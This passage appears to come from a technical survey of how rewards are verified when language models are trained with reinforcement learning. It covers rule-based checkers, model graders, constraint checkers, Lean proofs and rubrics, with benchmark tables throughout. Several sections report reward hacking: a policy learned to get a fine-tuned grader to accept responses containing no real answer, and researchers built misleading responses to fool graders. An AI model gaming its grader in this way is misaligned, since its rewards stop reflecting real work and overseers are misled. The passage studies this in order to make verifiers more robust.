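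1. **Extraction.** The program finds the last box and copies out k < −5. If the answer is in the middle of a paragraph, this step may return the wrong expression or nothing. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, describe a more flexible approach, which considers every candidate answer in the response and picks the one that best fits the question.
2. **Normalisation.** The program removes spaces, final full stops and LaTeX commands that affect only appearance, then compares the two strings. They still differ.
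3. **Numeric comparison.** If both answers are numbers, the program accepts a small difference between them. Here neither is a number, so it moves on. A careful program would apply the tolerance only to decimals, so that 10,001 could not pass for 10,000.
4. **Symbolic comparison.** A parser turns each string into a mathematical object, and algebra software tests whether the objects are equal. One is an inequality. The other is an interval, though a parser could also read it as a pair of coordinates. The program accepts the answer only if someone has written a rule that converts an inequality into the set of numbers that satisfy it.
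5. **Model grader.** If the rules have rejected the answer, a language model reads the question, the reference and the answer. Since k is a real number, k < −5 and (−∞, −5) mean the same thing, and the grader should accept.

Applying the rules first saves computing power and keeps correct answers that the rules accept from reaching a small model that might reject them. Huang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, used alone, recognised only 72% to 78% of correct answers, partly because it overthought easy cases. When the model checked only the answers the rules had rejected, the combined system recognised 90% to 98%.

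### How much the rules miss

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on responses to questions from four mathematical training sets. Precision was at least 0.99 on every set. Average recall was 0.86 for the simplest verifier, which mostly compares strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the other two, which also parse LaTeX. Better rules can therefore accept many correct answers that simpler rules reject, without a model grader.

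Recall was lowest on Skywork-OR1, the most difficult of the four sets, at 0.78 to 0.88. It also fell when stronger models wrote the responses, probably because they solved harder questions with more complicated answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set that includes physics and finance, the three verifiers had recalls of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58.

Rechecking the rejections with a model grader is difficult because they include nearly every wrong answer but only a few of the correct ones. Suppose the rules accept 92% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the model grader then accepts half of the remaining correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 responses. The last column applies Rad and colleagues' formula for the speed of learning under random errors.

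| Share of responses that are correct | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers let in | Change in speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 18 | −7% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | +2% |
| 90% | 36 | 2 | +13% |

On hard questions, even a grader that rejects 98% of wrong answers can do more harm than good. The grader helps more as the policy improves.

### A small model that repairs rejections

Xu and colleagues built a model grader of this kind, called TinyV, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 examples. Some came from their audit of Big-Math. For others, a larger model generated variations on the reference answers, and language models judged whether each was correct. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and returns "True" or "False".

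TinyV added only 6% to the computation needed for training because it runs only after Prime Verifier rejects an answer. A version that wrote out its reasoning before judging an answer performed about as well, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

The researchers trained two models with and without TinyV. The table shows their final accuracy.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
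|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that the same team built from questions where Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. Without it, the average gains shrink from 2.6 points to 0.2 and from 2.8 points to 1.6. Two scores fell slightly, though the loss on AMC is a single problem.

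The other three benchmarks may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier graded them and could have rejected correct answers in forms that TinyV had rewarded. But the researchers chose training questions on which the rules were known to fail, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set.

Another option is to train only on questions with simple answers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions from the DeepScaleR data set. The resulting models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, below the models trained on Big-Math with rules alone. The two data sets differ in other ways, but the result suggests that avoiding hard-to-check answers hurts performance.

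### Training with rules and a second grader

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with several graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, using either Math-Verify alone or Math-Verify followed by a model grader. The precision and recall below come from a fixed set of responses to DeepScaleR questions. The final column shows the trained model's average score on six mathematical benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 41.0.

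| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| With an ordinary 1.5B reasoning model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| With the same model, fine-tuned as a grader | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| With general-verifier, another fine-tuned 1.5B grader | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

Adding the ordinary reasoning model raised the score by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. More training with the rules alone did not raise the score to the same level. But the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 1.4%, and from 1.2% to 4.6% on the harder Skywork-OR1 set.

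General-verifier also helped on other data. In training on Skywork-OR1, it raised the average score from 58.7 to 60.6. In training on WebInstruct-Verified, it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%. This 3.6-point gain is surprisingly small, given that Math-Verify recognises fewer than half of the correct answers in WebInstruct-Verified. A likely reason is that a policy can learn to write answers in the forms that Math-Verify's rules accept.

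The fine-tuned version of the ordinary reasoning model did much worse than its recall suggested. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy did not. The policy had learned to submit responses that the grader accepted even though they contained no real answer. Performance later collapsed, but the score of 55.6 doesn't reflect this because it comes from the best point in the run. The same grader also failed on the other two data sets, where models trained with it scored 3.2 and 5.5 points below those trained with rules alone.

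### How well do current graders judge equivalence?

The xVerify graders are 14 language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for this task on about 43,000 labelled responses. To teach them equivalence, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite mathematical answers in three to five other forms. The graders return a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

On the researchers' test set, a 7-billion-parameter xVerify model graded 97.5% of responses correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. Most of this gap comes from tasks that Math-Verify was not built for, such as classifying text. On mathematics alone, the scores were 96.4% and 86.7%. On mathematical data sets that xVerify was not trained on, they were 94.9% and 87.7%.

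These scores also depend on how the researchers defined a correct answer. They told annotators that short answers such as names, places and dates had to match the reference string exactly. A grader trained on such labels could learn to reject a valid alternative name, and the test would count the rejection as correct.

Two independent benchmarks, both called VerifyBench, give a broader picture. The one by Yan and colleagues sorts questions by answer type. Its main set pairs each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect response. A hard set contains 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two.

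| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 72.6% |

Large models judge ordinary cases well, but they have trouble with some of the same differences in form that rule-based checkers get wrong. GPT-4o judged 96.9% of responses correctly when the answer was a whole number, but only 87.1% when it had several values and 78.1% when it was an equation. Models often rejected correct answers that listed values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified.

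The results on the hard set are even weaker than they look. Since 709 of its 1,000 responses are wrong, a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%, only 1.7 points below GPT-4o. On text answers, rejecting everything would score 50%, but Math-Verify scores 8.6%, so many of its errors there are probably cases where it returned no verdict.

The other VerifyBench, by Xuzhao Li, Xuchen Li and colleagues (2026), covers 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences. Human experts labelled one response to each question from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table compares an xVerify model with a general-purpose model that could reason before giving its verdict.

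| Subject | xVerify-8B accuracy | xVerify-8B recall | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6% | 55.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Physics | 92.6% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Chemistry | 96.3% | 96.5% | 92.6% | 95.9% |
| Biology | 89.2% | 91.1% | 84.3% | 92.9% |

In mathematics, xVerify-8B rejected 44% of the correct answers, even though its developers had measured an accuracy of about 95% on their own mathematical test sets. Training a model to judge equivalence doesn't guarantee that it will recognise equivalent answers to harder questions. Reasoning helped Qwen3-14B in mathematics, but Qwen3-14B was less accurate than xVerify in chemistry and biology.

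### Why test accuracy is a poor guide to training

The ranking of graders can change from one test to another. In the benchmark by Xuzhao Li's team, xVerify-3B was more accurate than general-verifier (89.4% against 79.0%). When Huang and colleagues tested both graders on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, they had the same average precision (0.90), but general-verifier had higher recall (0.86 against 0.78). The two teams used different questions and prompts, and Xuzhao Li's team gave every grader the prompt designed for xVerify.

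An even bigger problem is that a test set is fixed, while a policy changes in response to the grader. Huang and colleagues sampled about 8,200 rollouts per training step. If one response in a thousand has a feature that makes the grader accept a wrong answer, about eight such responses will appear in each step. The feature would barely affect the grader's test accuracy. But on a question where the other seven rollouts fail, the response with this feature gets an advantage of +2.65, so the feature becomes more common in later steps. Wrongful rejections are less dangerous in this respect, because the policy learns to avoid whatever triggers them.

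A grader's test accuracy is more informative when the policy cannot adapt to the grader. Yan and colleagues had a model write 64 solutions to each training question, used different graders to filter them, and trained the model to imitate the solutions that passed. Filtering with Qwen3-4B, which scored 92.0% on their main benchmark, gave better results than filtering with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 73.1%. Because the model wrote all the solutions before the graders saw them, it could not learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

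Huang and colleagues wrote wrong responses designed to fool graders. The xVerify models were almost never fooled. Graders that reason in writing were generally more vulnerable, possibly because a misleading response can influence that reasoning. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but they could still be fooled.

The researchers then used xVerify-3B as the second grader in a training run. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the best earlier run on the same data. The result is promising, but it comes from one run, and AIME is the only benchmark reported.

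A training run without exploitation doesn't prove that a grader is safe. The ordinary reasoning model, which gave the best average score in training, was also easy to fool with the deliberately misleading responses. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to discover such responses, but a stronger policy might find them.

### Using the grader's confidence as the reward

Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on responses collected while a policy was learning, so that it would see the changing and sometimes messy answers that occur in training. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the 160,000 labels. The team also replaced the grader's yes-or-no verdict with a soft reward based on its confidence:

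r = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

Here P(1) is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, and P(0) is the probability that the grader rejects it. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the soft reward is 0.9. In Su and colleagues' binary version, the grader samples its verdict, which gives the same average reward with more noise. The same is true of exact matching compared with VeriFree.

The table shows accuracy on college-level questions from 48 subjects, after training with three algorithms.

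| Training algorithm | Exact matching | Model grader, yes or no | Model grader, soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 30.3% |

Here the model grader supplied the whole reward, with no rule-based check before it. Exact matching is a weak baseline, and the 72-billion-parameter model that labelled the grader's training data also judged the final answers. Using the same model for both could favour policies trained with the grader, although its judgements agreed closely with people's on a sample of 500 answers. The gain over exact matching was smaller on outside benchmarks. For the RLOO policy, it was 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points in general reasoning.

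Soft rewards can also change which groups a policy learns from. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, and the grader gives seven of them a 1% chance of being correct and the eighth a 3% chance. With yes-or-no verdicts, the rewards would usually all be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. With soft rewards, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, so the eighth rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, as large as if it were the only correct answer in the group. This is useful if the eighth answer is nearly right, but training reinforces a mistake if the difference is only noise in the grader's confidence.

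### Where equivalence stops

In the prime-number task, even a perfect equivalence checker would reject 5 and 19 when the reference is 11 and 13. A policy that gave the three valid pairs equally often would be rewarded for only a third of its correct answers.

When the reference is wrong, better equivalence checking can reward more wrong answers. If the answer key gives the area of a triangle as 48 cm² instead of 24, a simple string comparison rewards only answers that match the key's text exactly. A better checker also rewards "48.0" and "forty-eight", but still rejects 24 in every form.

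Recall measurements can hide both problems. For example, General-verifier's combined recall of 98.7% means that it accepted 98.7% of the answers that matched the reference. It may have accepted a smaller share of all correct answers.

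## Can a grader test the solution instead of comparing it?

For some tasks, a grader can ignore the reference answer and test whether the response meets the conditions in the question. In the prime-number task, 5 and 19 would then pass as easily as 11 and 13. A program that tests answers in this way is a constraint checker. If a task has m conditions, and c_j(x, y) is 1 when response y meets condition j of question x and 0 otherwise, the reward is

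r(x, y) = c_1(x, y) · c_2(x, y) · … · c_m(x, y)

The product is 1 only if the response meets every condition. The reference answer doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose the task is to colour four points red, green or blue so that linked points have different colours. Links join A to B, A to C, B to C, and C to D. The checker checks that each point has one of the three colours, and that the two ends of each link have different colours.

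| Colours of A, B, C and D | Exact matching | Constraint checker |
|---|---|---|
| red, green, blue, red (the reference) | accepts | accepts |
| red, green, blue, green | rejects | accepts |
| blue, red, green, red | rejects | accepts |
| red, green, blue, blue | rejects | rejects |

There are 12 valid colourings, because A, B and C can share out the three colours in six ways, and D can then take either colour that C lacks. Exact matching accepts one of the 12, and the checker accepts them all. A more flexible comparison that treated the colour names as interchangeable would accept only six, because it would still require D to have the same colour as A.

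Errors in an answer key don't affect this checker, but it can accept wrong answers if the programmer leaves out a condition. For example, if the programmer forgets to check the response's colours against the list, a response that colours D yellow will pass. The ModeBench results also showed that accepting every valid answer doesn't ensure that a policy's answers stay varied.

### Checkers in programming contests

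Contest organisers already write such programs. As *AutoCode* (2025) explains, a problem that asks for any valid path through a graph needs a checker that tests the contestant's own path. *CodeElo* (2025) reports that 30 of 100 randomly selected contest problems needed a special judge, another name for such a checker. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that 6 of 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad needed one.

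Training data often comes without these checkers. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three training sets that have none: APPS, CodeContests and TACO, with between 10,000 and 26,433 problems each. Storing every valid output instead is rarely practical. A problem that asks for an order in which to do ten tasks, some of which must come before others, can have up to 1,814,400 valid answers.

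Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million submissions with known verdicts through the tests for 10,166 CodeContests problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions. The two main causes were missing checkers and invalid test inputs; about a third of the inputs that the data set's builders had generated were invalid. The study doesn't separate the two causes, so the number of problems affected by missing checkers is unknown.

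The researchers also compared training a 32-billion-parameter model on the original tests with training it on their own tests and checkers. Using their tests and checkers raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, by 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Because the tests and checkers changed together, this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checkers. *ScaleBox* (2026) compares exact matching with special checkers more directly, by training on a subset of about 1,200 problems. Exact matching lowered the rewards by rejecting correct programs, and the model trained with checkers reached higher and steadier single-attempt accuracy.

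*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) removed tasks with several solutions from its training data. This prevents the false negatives, but the policy can no longer practise finding different solutions on those tasks.

Language models can write the missing checkers, though not perfectly. In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model attacked each checker with wrong outputs that looked valid and with valid outputs that differed from the reference. On 1,000 problems that needed a checker, repairing the faults raised the share of correct programs accepted from 95.5% to 96.6%, and the share of incorrect programs rejected from 82.1% to 84.0%. Experts had to step in on fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems, because checking an output can itself be hard, as when a checker must decide whether two large graphs have the same structure.

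### How often do checkers make mistakes?

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026), Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues audited checkers for a mathematical task with many valid answers. They removed one condition from a theorem, which usually made it false, and asked a model for a counterexample. One theorem gives a fourth-degree equation for √a + √b and states that, if none of a, b and ab is a square, √a + √b satisfies no lower-degree equation with rational coefficients. Without the condition on a, a = 1 and b = 2 is a counterexample, because 1 + √2 satisfies x² − 2x − 1 = 0. There are infinitely many others, such as a = 4 and b = 2. For each altered theorem, a Python program checks that the remaining conditions hold and that the conclusion fails.

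One of the researchers reviewed 177 verdicts on models' answers and confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. About 3% of the rejections were mistakes, compared with 38.5% in the Big-Math audit, though with so few cases the true share could be as high as 9%.

Both wrongful rejections came from how the task was written, not from a fault in the checking program. In one case, the instructions to the model showed `Matrix` where the program required `sympy.Matrix`. In the other, the task wrongly assumed that the theorem was false without the missing condition, and the model correctly answered that no counterexample existed. That mistake resembles a wrong answer key. The reviewer also upheld several rejections in which the mathematics was right but the Python was wrong, so a model can lose its reward over a strict answer format even when the checker tests the right conditions. The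 number of such cases is unknown because only nine of the 76 rejections have written notes.

A training program also has to reward an answer only when every condition holds. Zouak and colleagues tried two rewards, and neither did this. Before training, Qwen3-4B made the conclusion false in 30% of its answers, and nearly all of these were valid counterexamples. After reinforcement learning, it made the conclusion false in about 60% of its answers, but only 50% were valid. The rest broke one of the remaining conditions.

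One of the two rewards gave partial credit for each condition met, so a failed attempt at a counterexample earned more than reporting that none existed. Over four runs, models trained with this reward recognised an average of 33% of true theorems as true, compared with 66% for models trained without partial credit.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) audits a grader that still uses a reference but compares results more flexibly. An agent sees examples of what a piece of scientific software does and writes a program that should behave the same way. The grader runs both programs on new inputs and compares their outputs by rules suited to the type of data. For example, numbers may differ slightly, and the parts of a three-dimensional shape may be listed in a different order.

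The researchers created 1,200 test cases by altering correct outputs, 400 in ways that should not matter and 800 in ways that should. The grader made nine errors, accepting three invalid outputs and rejecting six valid ones. Those six all described the right geometry with a different surface mesh. For instance, a program can split a square face into two triangles along either diagonal. The overall error rate was 0.75%, but the grader rejected a quarter of the 24 valid cases that involved geometry. The cases were artificial, so neither rate measures how often agents lose reward in practice.

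Correct solutions lost credit more often in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026), whose checkers run about seven tests on each physics solution. Among solutions that ran successfully and had the right final answer, 89.7% received full credit, 5.4% partial credit and 4.9% none. Some of the others may have deserved to lose credit, since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty physics.

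### Any valid proof, but of which statement?

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. It accepts any valid proof, whatever the method, so it needs no reference proof.

Lean also limits the harm from a wrong answer key. If the task is to prove that a triangle's area is 48 when it is 24, no proof exists, so every rollout gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. Answer matching would reward rollouts that answer 48.

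But Lean checks only the formal statement, and someone has to translate the original problem into it. A bad translation can make a problem impossible. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the familiar rule (a − b) + b = a fails whenever b is larger than a. A bad translation can also make a problem trivial. If the translator leaves "prime" out of the prime-number task, 0 and 24 become a valid answer. And if the translated assumptions contradict each other, a model can prove any conclusion from them.

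*VeriContest* (2026) describes an omission in a specification for Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs are correct. The task was to find the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or return −1 for both if the value was absent. The specification didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the output [−9, −8]. The researchers found the omission by running the specification on outputs they knew were wrong. *AuXSpec* (2026) applies a similar idea to Lean, training models to write specifications that a computer can test by running them.

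Such tests also need example answers, but a developer can use those answers to check the statement once, before training, instead of grading every response against them. Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so that kind of proof needs a model grader.

### Checks that only find faults

A grader can often test only some of a task's conditions. For example, a program that fails a sound test has a bug, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks one-sided because only their rejections are reliable.

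GRPO would reinforce every response that passes, including the wrong ones. The training method that the researchers proposed in November 2026, called NOPO, only makes rejected responses less likely. For each rejected response y to question x, the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the original model, and Δ is how much training has changed the response's log-probability. Training pushes the response's probability down with strength 2/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which is 1 at the start, when Δ is 0. With the experiments' β of 0.1, the strength falls to about 0.24 once Δ reaches −20, so training pushes less hard against a response that has already become rare.

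NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of the group that passed the check. If six of eight rollouts fail, each failure gets a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, the weight is zero, because the group contains no passing rollout for the policy to move towards.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The last three columns give the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Task set and check | Wrong responses caught | Accepted responses that were wrong | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
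|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| TACO, public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
| ZebraLogic, format and allowed values | 34.8% | 73.0% | 71.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench, model looks for its own errors | 12.5% | 46.3% | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

NOPO's lead was smallest on OlympiadBench, where the check caught only one wrong answer in eight. With the larger Qwen3-8B, NOPO did slightly worse than GRPO on that set. So a one-sided check has to catch a reasonable share of wrong answers to be useful, no matter how reliable its rejections are.

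NOPO mainly widened the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts. With 512 attempts at each CodeContests problem, the NOPO model solved 67.0%, compared with 48.5% for the GRPO model and 51.1% for the original. With a single attempt, the GRPO model did better, solving 37.2% to the NOPO model's 26.9%. These results are all on the training problems, though with stricter tests. On three other sets of coding problems, the NOPO model solved an average of 29.5% within 16 attempts and the GRPO model 23.3%.

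The public tests may reject some correct programs, because they require an exact output even when a problem has several valid ones. Xu and colleagues treat every rejection by these tests as correct. The measurements could not detect wrongful rejections, because the full test suite used to judge correctness included the same public tests.

By contrast, verifiers that match a reference answer are usually right when they accept an answer, but many of their rejections are wrong. With such a verifier, NOPO would learn only from the rejections, which are less reliable than the acceptances.

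### Which tasks can a grader test?

A task can be very hard to solve and still easy to check. The table gives some simple cases.

| Task | How to test an answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph | Compare the colours at the ends of each link | Nothing |
| Integrate sin 2x | Differentiate the answer | Whether the answer includes the constant C |
| Solve x² = 9 | Substitute each value | Whether a solution is missing |
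| Find the shortest route | Confirm that the route exists and add up its length | Whether a shorter route exists |
| Name the largest city in Ohio | Look up outside facts | Whether those facts are right and up to date |

The checks for the equation and the route can expose a false solution or an impossible route, but they can't confirm that every solution has been found or that the route is the shortest. A stored value can supply the missing information. For the route, a grader could compare the length with a known minimum and then test the route itself, so that every shortest route would pass. One of the olympiad checkers in *Beyond the Verdict* similarly verifies the reported optimum and then tests the construction given to support it.

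Other tasks have conditions that a program can't easily test. The Python checkers for counterexamples work for much of undergraduate algebra, but Zouak and colleagues note that they don't extend to topology or general higher-order logic. A program can check the length and format of a summary or an essay, but whether the writing is accurate, clear and well argued is a matter of judgement.

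## Do rubrics accept what a single reference rejects?

A rubric can accept several good answers, but only if its criteria describe what the question calls for and not what the reference happens to contain. Language models often write the rubrics used in training after reading a reference answer, and they can turn that answer's particular choices into requirements.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for response y to question x as

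r(x, y) = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here c_j is 1 if a model grader marks the response as meeting criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is that criterion's weight.

Suppose a gardener asks how to keep slugs off lettuces without harming hedgehogs. The reference answer recommends nematodes, microscopic worms that kill slugs. One response also recommends nematodes and explains how and when to apply them. Another suggests picking the slugs off by hand and warns against poisonous pellets, but doesn't say when to look for the slugs. A third recommends the pellets and explains how and when to use them.

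| Criterion | Weight | Nematodes | Picking by hand | Pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a method that works against slugs | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| The method is safe for hedgehogs | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains how and when to use it | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Warns against poisonous pellets | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The two good answers score almost the same, although they recommend different things. A grader that scored similarity to the reference would probably mark down the second.

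If the first criterion is instead "Recommends nematodes", the first response still scores 0.87, but the response recommending picking by hand falls to 0.47, less than the pellets response earned under the original rubric. Changing one criterion brings back most of the problem with a single reference. Gunjal and colleagues point out that ordinary answer matching is a special case of the formula, a rubric whose only criterion is that the response matches the reference.

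The pellets earn more than half marks despite failing the safety criterion, because in a weighted sum, points from other criteria can make up for a failure. The constraint checkers described earlier multiply their conditions, so a single failure brings the reward to 0. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, so that the grader decides how much each criterion counts. This version gave their best results overall.

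### Do rubrics train better models than references?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on another 1,000 prompts from the set.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, with no reference | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, by comparison with a reference | 31.7% |
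| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

The paper's best-known figure, a relative gain of up to 31%, compares rubrics with ratings that used no reference. Over ratings that did use one, rubrics based on the same kind of reference gained 4.2 points in this experiment. Rubrics written without a reference gained only 0.3 points, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better. In a further test, six models wrote rubrics without references, and the resulting scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from combining a rubric with a reference, not from replacing the reference. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them.

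A second comparison covers a wider range of tasks. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and its own rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with four rewards and tested it on seven benchmarks. One benchmark, IFEval, tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The last column below excludes IFEval.

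| Source of the reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of all seven | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement, no reference or rubric | 44.43 | 34.20 | 49.53 | 52.08 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 10.54 | 46.25 | 52.20 |
| One general rubric for every question | 45.97 | 45.66 | 51.79 | 52.81 |
| A separate rubric for each question | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.69 | 52.32 |

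The reference reward has the lowest average, but nearly all of the difference comes from IFEval. Without that benchmark, the four averages are within 0.8 points of each other.

On IFEval, a version of the model trained only to predict the text of the source documents scored higher, at 39.39, so training on similarity to a reference probably damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the task, since a response can satisfy a word limit or include a keyword without resembling any particular text. A grader that measures similarity may give little credit for following such an instruction.

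On HealthBench, the order is almost reversed, with the reference reward doing best and the question-specific rubrics doing worst, behind even a grader with no guidance. This conflicts with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics beat the reference on the same benchmark. Their model was trained on HealthBench prompts, while the *ARES* model was trained on questions from many fields, and the two teams used different graders and base models. Neither experiment shows which difference matters. Both measure overall performance, so they can't show how often a rubric accepts a good answer that differs from the reference.

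### How the reference gets into the rubric

An example from the medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues released shows how a rubric can preserve a reference's choices. The task is to determine from test results how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a standard formula to calculate a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, but recommends about 150 because correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous.

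The rubric gives credit for the formula, the calculation and the explanation for giving only part of the dose. But an essential criterion also requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, the reference's dose. A response could make the same calculation, urge the same caution and choose a different partial dose. Whether that dose would be as good is a medical question, but the response would fail the criterion either way.

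With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used to sum criteria, failing this one lowers the response's score from 1 to 0.81, whereas a strict match would give 0. But partial credit can help less in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the other seven rollouts in the group score 1, the response with the different dose gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. Without that division, the advantage would be −0.17. Real rubric scores usually vary more within a group, which reduces the effect of a single criterion.

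*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in one version of a system that writes and revises rubrics. A language model compared a candidate response with an expert's response and listed the candidate's flaws, and another step turned these flaws into new criteria. The criteria tended to treat the expert's details and choices as requirements, so they risked penalising valid alternatives. The researchers left the step out of the final system, but they don't report how often it produced such criteria.

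The final system still uses expert material where it is available, but its instructions describe an expert response as one example and state that other good responses should also pass. It also filters criteria by how real responses score. For each criterion, the system calculates

edge = (share of a stronger model's responses that pass) − (share of a weaker model's responses that pass)

It removes a criterion if the edge is below −0.10 or if a language model judges that a weak or evasive response could satisfy it.

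This filter identified a bad criterion for a question about a friend whose throat had swollen after eating peanuts. The criterion penalised stating with certainty that the friend had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. It therefore favoured a response that called anaphylaxis a possibility over one that stated the diagnosis outright, although the physicians' rubric rated the second response higher. Removing this criterion and several others restored the physicians' ranking.

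The edge is less useful against a criterion that copies the reference. Suppose all five of the stronger model's responses recommend nematodes for the slugs, and so does one of the weaker model's three. "Recommends nematodes" then has an edge of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and looks like an excellent criterion. The filter can detect that a requirement favours weaker responses, but it can't detect that a requirement is unnecessary if every good response in the sample happens to meet it.

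Of the automatic methods compared, Rubricon produced the rubrics that ranked responses most like expert rubrics did. The average rank correlation was 0.428, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the next best method reached 0.393. Models' rubrics and experts' rubrics therefore still often disagree about which of two responses is better.

### Rubrics that penalise honest answers

Generated rubrics can be too narrow even when the model that writes them never sees a reference. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. They had experts write a rubric for each question from the question alone, then compared how well graders chose the preferred response using different rubrics.

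One user asks for a program that converts database queries from the SQL language to the format used by the MongoDB database and handles "all the cases". No program can realistically do this. One response acknowledges the limit and offers a converter for a defined subset of cases, while the other claims to cover everything but handles only some cases. The experts' rubric requires the response to acknowledge the limit, so it favours the first. The generated rubric favours the second because it requires complete coverage, along with particular software libraries that the user never mentioned.

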